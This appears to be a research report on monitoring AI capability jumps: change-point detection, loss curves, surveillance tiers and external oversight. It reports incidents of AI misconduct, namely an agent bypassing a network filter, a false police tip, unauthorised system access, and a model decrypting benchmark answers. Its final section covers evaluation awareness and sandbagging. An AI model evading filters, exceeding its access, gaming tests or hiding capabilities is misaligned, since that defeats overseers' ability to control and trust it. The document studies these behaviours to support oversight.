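Detecting a change in the pace of progress requires a long series of scores, but most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, treating each benchmark as a single test item. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On the original scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

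Ho and colleagues then used artificial data to test whether they could detect a sudden doubling of this pace. In a typical simulation, they generated 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, with faster improvement from the start of 2027. They tested each model on a quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores too close to 0% or 100%. Using only the remaining scores, the detector estimated each model's capability, selected each model that was more capable than all earlier ones, and fitted two straight lines with a break at the date that gave the best fit. It reported an acceleration if the second slope exceeded the first by a large enough factor.

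Detection took two to three months when noise was moderate and a twofold acceleration affected every model. Ho and colleagues call this reliable, but they report delays, not the percentage of accelerations detected. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Even fourfold and eightfold accelerations took almost as long to detect as a twofold one.

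In simulations without any acceleration, the detector falsely reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. At the 38% rate, an alarm would multiply the odds of an acceleration by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, even if the detector never missed one. That would raise a 10% probability of acceleration to about 23%. Letting the detector choose the date of the break probably contributes to the false alarms, because it can select the date at which chance variation makes the later slope look steepest. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only to flag cases for further investigation, and suggest that sequential testing, which includes CUSUM, might do better.

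### The speed-up of 2024

On the real scores, the same procedure identified a break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. That threshold was a poor choice for detecting a doubling, because if the pace had exactly doubled, an unbiased estimate would fall below 2 about half the time, however good the data.

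The date is also uncertain. Analysts usually credit the speed-up to reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, but the estimated break came several months before the first such model. When Ho and colleagues added older models, the estimated break moved to the middle of the year and the factor fell to 1.7.

METR's time horizons showed a similar change. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but noted, based on only six data points, that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024. A later update with more models gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. METR's first report came out in March 2025, so even a tentative warning took almost a year, much longer than the two to three months in the simulations.

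Part of this break could come from the scale, because the best models were then passing through the 2-to-30-minute range that Fithian found unusually easy to cross. Ho and colleagues' conversion gives GPT-4o a time horizon of about 7 minutes and o1, an early reasoning model, about 46. ErnestScribbler points out that the doubling time itself could also be wrong if METR had more skilled people time the harder tasks. Only METR has the data to check this.

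Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to the early part of each series. It then measured how well each curve predicted the next six months, added one more result and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a flexible curve just because it fits past noise.

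Whether Epoch AI found an acceleration depended on the metric. It found one on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described all three best. There was a jump up to the reasoning-model line, which was also two to three times as steep, so 2024 brought both a capability jump and a trend break. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate.

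The fourth metric, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend would be hard to detect. The three metrics that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best, so they are weak evidence about other skills.

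The way analysts prepare the data could also affect the results. If they carry the best score forward from day to day, a burst of releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways, including one that used only the main numbered releases from three developers and one that drew straight lines between record scores. Its main conclusions were the same in all four.

### One training run, two sets of dates

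Successive checkpoints of a single model are closer to the data a monitor of a continually learning system would collect. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small language model on 100 million words and saved checkpoints from step 100 to step 30,800. They tested each checkpoint on 67 categories of English grammar, using 1,000 sentence pairs per category. Each pair had one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model that had learned the rule would assign a higher probability to the grammatical one.

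They then used two methods to date the moment when the model began to treat the two kinds of sentence differently. One they call CUSUM, but it is not Page's detector. It takes the finished series, splits it at every possible checkpoint and chooses the split with the largest difference between the average before and the average after. The other used ruptures, a software library that divides a series into segments that are each as uniform as possible. The two often disagreed widely:

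| Grammar category | Step found by CUSUM | Step found by ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| Adjunct islands | 2,300 | 4,900 |
| Causative verbs | 30,000 | 8,200 |
| Determiner–noun agreement, first set | 20,000 | 6,850 |
| Questions with an object gap | 350 | 9,750 |

In nine categories, the model ranked the wrong sentences above the right ones early in training and below them later. For these categories, CUSUM dated the change to step 20,367 on average, and ruptures dated it to step 6,994.

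The CUSUM dates are probably less reliable than the ruptures dates. Near either end of a series, one of the two averages that CUSUM compares comes from only a few checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints and no real change, the difference between the averages is about 2.3 times as noisy for a split after the fifth checkpoint as for one in the middle, so the largest difference will often fall near an end by chance. The usual version of this statistic corrects for that by giving lopsided splits less weight. However, for the 44 categories in which the model ended up preferring grammatical sentences, all the ruptures dates fall on just five checkpoints, which suggests that ruptures considered only a coarse selection of them. The model may also have learned some rules gradually, in which case no single date is right.

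In 24 of the 67 categories, the model settled early on a preference for the ungrammatical sentences and kept it. Manna and colleagues' methods found change points in those categories too. A detector that responds to any change, not only to improvement, would therefore have raised alarms as the model learned to prefer the wrong sentences.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the held-out loss of 13 models the company had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model on the same text from its codebase after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156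 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio is less precise than it looks because the first slope is close to zero. If loss had been falling by 0.015 a year before the break, the ratio would be about 10, and if by 0.04, about 4. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, reports that METR's own estimates ranged from four to ten across different fits. The difference between the slopes, about 0.13 a year, is a better measure of the change.

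A break that large is unlikely to be chance, but there are at least three possible explanations. One is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the data as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

The second explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that this should be the null hypothesis. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months after Spud, which leaves time for another large training run of three to four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems,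 applied the ideas it had saved up and used computing power it already had. The timing fits well. Later models could help distinguish the two explanations. A backlog eventually runs out, so if loss keeps falling at the new rate through several more generations of models, catching up becomes less convincing.

Third, a measurement artefact may explain the curve's shape, a worry Mowshowitz attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. OpenAI concedes that the held-out text is small. It also used a different tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, from GPT-4o onwards, and may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer packed 5% more text into each token, loss per token would rise by about 5% even if the model were no worse. That would hide some early progress and make the first slope too flat. But the switch came in 2024, so it cannot explain why loss fell so steeply two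 years later.

Changes in training data are harder to rule out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and the data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. They scored the models on simple benchmarks because they thought loss on a fixed text could not fairly compare models trained on different data. OpenAI's chart makes that kind of comparison. If OpenAI's newer models had trained on more code resembling the company's own, their loss would have fallen faster on this text than on most others.

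Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in two capability indexes, the ECI and METR's own. In a research note on 5 December, METR researchers offered a hypothesis. Models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason step by step, and improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have combined lower loss and better use of long outputs in different proportions over the years, which could explain why the indexes stayed on trend.

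### Loss as a common limit

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Under this proposal, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had never flattened as OpenAI's had. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their numbers are not comparable.

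Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. In an example from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the two models are 0.74 units apart, or about 16 months of progress at the usual pace. Mowshowitz likewise sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

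A limit on loss could also give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. They could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

Some of these problems disappear when an evaluator monitors a single system. The tokenizer and held-out text can stay the same, so a change in loss means the model has changed. But the omission of reinforcement learning becomes more serious, because Cursor used reinforcement learning to update Composer from live use. A detector based only on loss could miss most of what such a system learns. Loss would be a useful second signal alongside a probe set, but it could not replace one.

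### A jump, a steeper slope or both

Most analysts agree that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen faster since late 2025, but they disagree about the form of the change. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and analysed AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. They estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

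That interval covers only statistical noise. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true factor near 1.3 or near 3.

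In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it valid to read the public models alone as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same slope before and after, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the newest of these raised the estimated factor from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with several different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos together with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. If the slope changes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, the factor is 1.69. A line through the smaller Opus models alone is steeper than the Mythos line, perhaps because Anthropic can now use Mythos to train them. dprkay also warns that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise. Two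 of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, which may mean they are different checkpoints from the same pretraining run. If so, they add less evidence than two independent models would.

The cause is just as disputed. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), separated the ECI by developer. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company's slope therefore doubled once, at different times, and the slope of the frontier as a whole did not double twice. Anthropic's break could be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving later than at OpenAI.

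METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. For AI to double the pace of overall progress through better methods alone, Cotra calculates that those methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times, and by perhaps ten times to keep up the pace as good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with the calculation, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's guess because of Anthropic's redactions.

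### Why a dozen models rarely settle it

A worked example shows how little can be learned from a short series. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months, and its models' index scores rise by 15 points a year. After six models, the slope doubles to 30 points a year without a jump, and six more models follow. These slopes are close to those in the Anthropic data. An analyst fits the scores in three ways: with one straight line, with a line that changes slope, and with a line that jumps upward at whichever date fits best.

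The true change is a steeper slope, but a line with a jump also passes close to all 12 points if the analyst places the jump between the ninth and tenth models and makes the line on both sides somewhat steeper than the old trend. The table gives typical likelihood ratios in favour of the true explanation for different amounts of noise in each score.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Steeper slope against no change, 12 models | Steeper slope against a jump, 12 models | Steeper slope against a jump, 18 models |
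|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 190,000 to 1 | 140 to 1 | Over 1 million to 1 |
| 3 points | 21 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| 5 points | 3 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

With noise of 3 points, 12 models give fairly good evidence that something changed but hardly any evidence of what changed. Another year of data, with six more models, would largely settle that question. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because the analyst also has to estimate the noise and search for the date of the change.

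Running more test items would reduce only part of this noise. Models also differ in size, training data and what their developers chose to emphasise, so a model can score above or below the trend even when the measurement is exact. A daily probe of one system avoids most of these differences and produces 180 readings in six months. This is the main reason to expect detectors to work better on a probe set than they have on successive releases, although ordinary updates would still cause some real fluctuation.

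### When a higher score is not a gain in ability

A clear jump in a score may not reflect a change in capability. Safety training makes models refuse many questions about dangerous biology, and a benchmark usually marks a refusal as wrong. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70% of the questions in a biology test but refuses half of all the questions, regardless of whether it could answer them. It scores 35%. If an update cuts refusals to 10%, the score rises to 63% with no change in capability.

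With 100 questions a day, that rise is about six times the standard error of one score, so a Shewhart chart or CUSUM would raise an alarm almost at once. The alarm would be statistically correct and might deserve an urgent response, since users could now get answers that the model used to withhold, but it would not be evidence of a capability jump.

An evaluator can separate the two by tracking refusals separately and measuring accuracy only on the questions the model answers. In this example, that accuracy stays at 70% throughout. The check can fail if the model mainly refuses the hardest questions, because a change in refusals then changes how hard the answered questions are. It is safer to test a version that the developer has trained not to refuse, and to compare its score before and after the update.

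## How should a capability surveillance system be designed?

An alarm is useful only if someone can check it and act before the new ability causes harm. Public health agencies have the same problem with disease outbreaks, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has published criteria for judging systems that detect them. Hospitals and medical regulators have also dealt with AI systems that change in use, though for less time.

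### Criteria from public health

In 2001, German, Lee and colleagues, in *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, set out nine criteria for the CDC. Four of them apply most directly to AI:

| Criterion | In public health | For AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of real outbreaks that the system detects | Share of real jumps that raise an alarm |
| Share of true alarms | Share of alarms that turn out to be outbreaks | Share of alarms that follow a real jump |
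| Timeliness | Time between steps, such as from symptoms to report | Time from the jump to a pause or rollback |
| Representativeness | Whether recorded cases match real ones by time, place and person | Whether the probe set covers the dangerous skills, and the tools people use with the system |

A lower alarm threshold raises sensitivity but also raises the share of alarms that are false. How quickly a system must report a problem depends on what can happen before it does. In one system for *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes dysentery, a typical case reached health officials 11 days after symptoms began. By then the patient could have infected other people, who could have infected more. German and colleagues considered this too slow to control the disease. A system for capability jumps would need to report a jump before someone could discover the new ability and misuse it, but nobody has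 measured how long that takes.

The representativeness of the probe set limits the system's sensitivity. Suppose the probes cover 60% of the skills in which a dangerous jump could happen, and the detector catches 95% of the jumps in those skills. The system then catches 57% of all dangerous jumps. A perfect detector would raise that to 60%, while complete coverage would raise it to 95%.

Health officials in England and Wales have long used the Farrington algorithm, an outbreak detector published in 1996, to screen weekly laboratory reports of infections. For each organism, it fits a trend to counts from the same time of year in the previous five years, gives less weight to past weeks that look like outbreaks, and flags the latest count if it is above an upper limit. The original algorithm raised many false alarms because it screened hundreds of organisms, and a revision published in 2013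 greatly reduced their number. Giving less weight to unusual weeks would also protect an AI baseline from a week of faulty grading. But a capability jump, unlike an outbreak, usually lasts, so the evaluator needs a new baseline after confirming one. A continually learning system also has no five-year history to draw on.

There is less evidence that early-warning systems improve health. In a 2004 paper for the CDC, *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet established how useful these systems were. More traditional surveillance has had some measurable successes. In Kentucky in 1983, health workers asked for reports of hepatitis A instead of waiting for them. They found nine extra cases and prevented an estimated seven more by treating contacts. The work cost $4,299, or about $614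 per case prevented.

Buehler and colleagues note that health departments have typically learned of outbreaks from accumulating case reports, or from doctors and laboratories that noticed a cluster. An AI developer should likewise make it easy for engineers, testers and users to report that a system has done something it could not do before. Sudden limp paralysis is so rare and serious that a single case prompts an investigation for polio. A system's first success on a dangerous task that no earlier system had solved could also prompt an investigation, without waiting for a statistical alarm.

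A lack of alarms is reassuring only if there is evidence that the monitor can detect jumps of the relevant kind and size. Real jumps are too rare to provide that evidence, so evaluators would need drills. Buehler and colleagues recommend adding simulated disease outbreaks to real historical data, and evaluators could similarly add artificial jumps to old probe scores. A more demanding drill would be to secretly replace the system with a more capable one for a few weeks, which would test the staff as well as the statistical methods. If the monitor detected 20 out of 20 test jumps of one kind, its sensitivity to that kind of jump would be at least 86%, with 95% confidence.

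### Medical AI that changes in use

Medical AI is a closer comparison, because hospitals already use software whose performance can shift when the scanners, the patients or the software itself changes. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, applied CUSUM to this problem. They first simulated sudden changes in a model's average performance. They then removed noise from the breast images in a collection that came after a chosen date, and tracked how often a mammography program correctly cleared healthy patients (its specificity). With suitable settings, CUSUM quickly detected relatively small shifts and raised few false alarms. In both tests, however, the researchers introduced the change themselves and knew its date.

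In 2021, the biostatistician Jean Feng and colleagues examined "biocreep", the slow decline in a medical algorithm's performance that can occur when a regulator approves a series of updates because each seems about as good as the last. A dangerous capability can rise gradually in the same way, so a monitor also needs the last fully evaluated checkpoint as a fixed reference. In 2022, Feng and colleagues proposed that hospitals set up permanent teams to monitor and update clinical AI, using tools such as control charts.

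The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates to medical devices in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

Developers of general-purpose AI could set tests and acceptance limits before they create an update. They could not list every change in advance, because most of what a continually learning system learns from its users is unplanned, but they could limit the outcome. For example, a plan could let a developer deploy updates freely as long as no score on a dangerous skill rises more than 4 percentage points above its level at the last full evaluation.

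Medical monitoring is mainly used to detect deterioration, which the manufacturer also wants to fix, whereas capability monitoring is used to detect improvement, which customers want and the developer may be reluctant to reverse. However, an AI evaluator can score probe items immediately because their answers are known, while a hospital may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer.

### How many alarms would be true?

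Suppose an evaluator tracks 50 skills, as in the earlier example, and one of them jumps each year. If each skill's CUSUM gives a false alarm every 938 days on average, the 50 charts together give about 19.5 false alarms a year. Even if the monitor catches the real jump, only about 5% of alarms are true. The stricter threshold from that example cuts false alarms to 0.39 a year, so about 72% of alarms are true, but detection takes about eight days longer.

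A rerun can achieve nearly the same result without most of the extra delay. Suppose the evaluator keeps the lower threshold but tests the flagged skill on 1,600 new items after each alarm, and dismisses the alarm unless the score is above 22%. The score exceeds 22% only about 2% of the time if the true pass rate is still 20%, but about 97% of the time if it has risen to 24%. The rerun therefore cuts false alarms from 19.5 a year to about 0.4.

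| Design | Average delay | False alarms a year | True share, one jump a year | True share, one jump a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 10 days | 19.5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Stricter threshold | 18 days | 0.39 | 72% | 20% |
| Lower threshold with rerun | 10 days plus the rerun | 0.4 | 70% | 19% |

The reruns add little to the cost. The 50 daily probes use about 1.8 million items a year, and about 20 reruns would add 33,000, or less than 2%. If every item were an agent task at $2 to $3 per attempt, the probes would cost $3.7 million to $5.5 million a year and the reruns $66,000 to $98,000. Most evaluators would therefore need to use short questions for most skills and keep agent tasks for the most dangerous skills.

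These figures assume independent scores. With the correlation of 0.3 considered earlier, the 50 charts would produce about 180 false alarms a year. Even if reruns removed 98% of those, only about 20% of the remaining alarms would be true. The evaluator should also rerun the frozen reference model, in case a faulty grader caused the alarm.

A low share of true alarms can be acceptable. Buehler and colleagues note that in surveillance for bioterrorism the share will stay near zero as long as attacks are extremely unlikely. If dangerous jumps come once a decade, even the stricter threshold gives four false alarms for every true one. That is one unnecessary evaluation every two and a half years, which a large developer can easily manage. The number of false alarms a year matters more to the staff because it determines their workload. If each of the 20 alarms a year at the lower threshold led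 directly to a two-week evaluation, the evaluations would take up about 40 weeks of the year. People who investigate almost constantly and find nothing may stop taking alarms seriously. Buehler and colleagues recommend checking whether such complacency has ever led a health department to miss a real event.

### A design in four tiers

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a tiered system the company already uses to monitor its models. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning. The system pages the safety, security and research teams about the most serious alerts. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the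 activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

This system looks for harmful actions, so it would not notice a new ability that the model had not used. But two of its features suit capability surveillance. Cheap checks decide where to spend expensive ones, and the activity stops by default unless someone can justify continuing. A capability version could have these tiers:

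| Tier | Who sees the result | What the developer decides in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Daily probe of a frozen copy | Monitoring team and an outside body, but not the team that trains the model | Skills, item bank, baseline and alarm threshold |
| 2. Rerun on fresh items, with the reference model alongside, within a day | The same people | Number of items, score needed to dismiss the alarm, and checks for refusals and technical faults |
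| 3. Confirmatory evaluation, in one to two weeks | Evaluators, a safety lead outside the product team and the outside body | Tests, budget for elicitation, and results that count as dangerous |
| 4. Pause or rollback | A named executive, the outside body and, for a confirmed danger, the regulator | Who can order it, which checkpoint to restore and what evidence would lift it |

The training team should not see the probe scores, so it can't use them to choose between checkpoints. The monitoring team should keep a record of every alarm, including how long each step took and what it found. Each scheduled evaluation shows whether the monitor missed anything.

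Tier 3 requires judgement. Buehler and colleagues write that a statistical deviation can justify an investigation but is not enough to define an outbreak. Officials also consider how severe the disease is, whether they can do anything about it and how much a response would cost. Similarly, a jump from 20% to 24% on a set of hacking questions may be real but make no practical difference to an attacker. The confirmatory evaluation must establish whether the system can now complete harmful tasks that it could not before.

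The developer also has to decide which version users get during that evaluation. If the flagged version stays in service, users have access to it for about 25 days after the jump: 10 until the alarm, 1 for the rerun and 14 for the evaluation. If the developer restores an earlier checkpoint as soon as the rerun confirms the alarm, they have access for about 11 days, and the evaluators can test a frozen copy of the flagged version. With one real jump a year, the rerun would confirm about 1.4 alarms a year, so users would spend about 19 days a year on an older version, 6 of them because of false alarms. That seems reasonable for the most dangerous skills. Without the rerun, users would spend about 286 days a year on an older version, which no developer would accept.

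The restored checkpoint has to come from well before the estimated date of the jump, because that estimate can be wrong by several days. The developer would also need to restore the system's memory and tools to their earlier state.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar process in simulated robots whose skills came as replaceable software modules. Each new module went through compatibility checks and a sandbox, then ran in "shadow" alongside the old module before it could take control. The system kept monitoring it afterwards. The study compared this staged process with installing every upgrade immediately, over six rounds of upgrades and 15 random seeds. By the last round, 60% of the immediate activations were unsafe, while the staged process had no unsafe activations in any round. The robots' task success was 67.4% with the staged process and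 72.9% with immediate installation. Shadow running exposed 40% of the regressions that the sandbox had missed.

Even in a simulation with clearly separated modules, rollback worked in only 79.8% of the cases where a module's behaviour drifted after activation. A language model's skills share the same weights, so developers can't remove one skill by swapping a module. Restoring a whole earlier checkpoint is simpler, but it discards everything useful the system has learned since. It also doesn't affect copies of the weights outside the developer's control or malicious software that users have already obtained.

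### How quickly developers respond

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it 3 minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, although the company had announced its 30-minute rule a month earlier.

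OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that is connected to every research job running a model and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails, so a breakdown like the one in September should lead to a halt. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem or decide what to do about it.

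Those earlier steps can take months. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model had been asked to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this kind of behaviour has had minimal real-world impact so far and that the company is trying to publish such reports more often.

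Neither incident involved a capability jump, since filling in a web form is an old ability, but both show where time can be lost. In the four-tier design, CUSUM needs about 10 days to detect a small jump, so cutting the final halt from two and a half hours to 35 seconds would shorten the total response by only about 1%. Finding the right people, agreeing on what the result means and telling those affected could add far more time. Drills should therefore measure the whole period from the planted jump to the restored checkpoint.

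### Who should run the monitor?

The developer is best placed to run the daily probe. It has every checkpoint, can freeze a copy, and can test a version without the safeguards that make a released model refuse dangerous questions. But a confirmed alarm may require the developer to withdraw a product or stop training, so the developer should not be the only one to decide whether an alarm is confirmed.

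The dispute over OpenAI's models in July illustrates the conflict of interest. OpenAI's framework commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 25 July, after OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that outside safety experts thought the company might already have passed its own limit. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the level, as it later did for Astra. Outsiders had no series of test scores to check either judgement against.

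Outside access can also reveal gaps in a developer's own search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

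Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident themselves, so their discovery is not evidence that METR would have spotted it. But they found it because they had to assemble complete records for someone else, and requiring AI developers to send probe results to an outside body could have a similar effect.

Letting outsiders run dangerous tests adds risk, because each additional organisation running unsafeguarded models is another place where containment can fail. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

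Outsiders don't need the weights for the daily probe. The developer could run the tests in its own secure environment and send every score to the outside body automatically, before anyone at the company can decide whether to share it. The outside body could write part of the item bank and keep that part secret, recalculate the CUSUM sums, and order a confirmatory evaluation if a sum exceeds the threshold. It could also use a cheap change test, such as log-probability tracking, to check that the public is using the same version the developer tested. The outside body's evaluators would need deeper access only after a rerun had confirmed an alarm, which in the example would happen about 1.4 times a year.

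## Can monitoring catch a system that hides its capabilities?

The detectors described so far assume that the system does its best on the probe set. If it gains an ability without showing it there, no alarm goes off, and the outside body sees the same scores as the developer. No statistical method can correct this from the scores alone. Evaluators can instead change a copy of the system before testing it, usually by briefly training it to perform well. In experiments this has worked well on models that researchers built to hide an ability, but it may work less well on a system that hides one without having been built to.

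### Why a gain may not show

Weak elicitation can understate a model's capabilities even when the model isn't hiding them. The evaluator may have chosen a poor prompt, too few tokens or the wrong tools. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by Britain's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained several models on a single worked solution to a test question. Two models that were not hiding capabilities then improved by 10 percentage points, one on difficult science questions and the other on a set of reasoning tasks. Ordinary testing had understated each model's score by more than twice the 4-point jump in the running example.

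Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to tell that it is being tested, has grown quickly. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says their team first saw a model remark unprompted on being tested in Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. The review *where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10% to 15% for Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near the American level within months. OpenAI discusses the problem in *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that the company's newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give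 the answers evaluators expect.

OpenAI found that reasoning about the test situation increased during reinforcement learning meant to improve the capabilities of o3 and newer models, so a system that keeps training could get better at recognising its probes as it becomes more capable. Counting a model's remarks about being tested is an unreliable way to measure its awareness of the test, since the review describes Claude Mythos acting on such awareness with no trace in its written reasoning.

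Recognising a test does not always change a model's results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and naming a wrong purpose made them worse.

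A newer model seems to react more strongly to being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. Both studies concern what models tend to do, not what they can do. If the effect is real, though, a system's response to being tested can change abruptly from one version to the next.

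A model's awareness that it is being tested can also inflate its capability score. In some runs of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026). A monitor could mistake the first such success for a jump in research ability.

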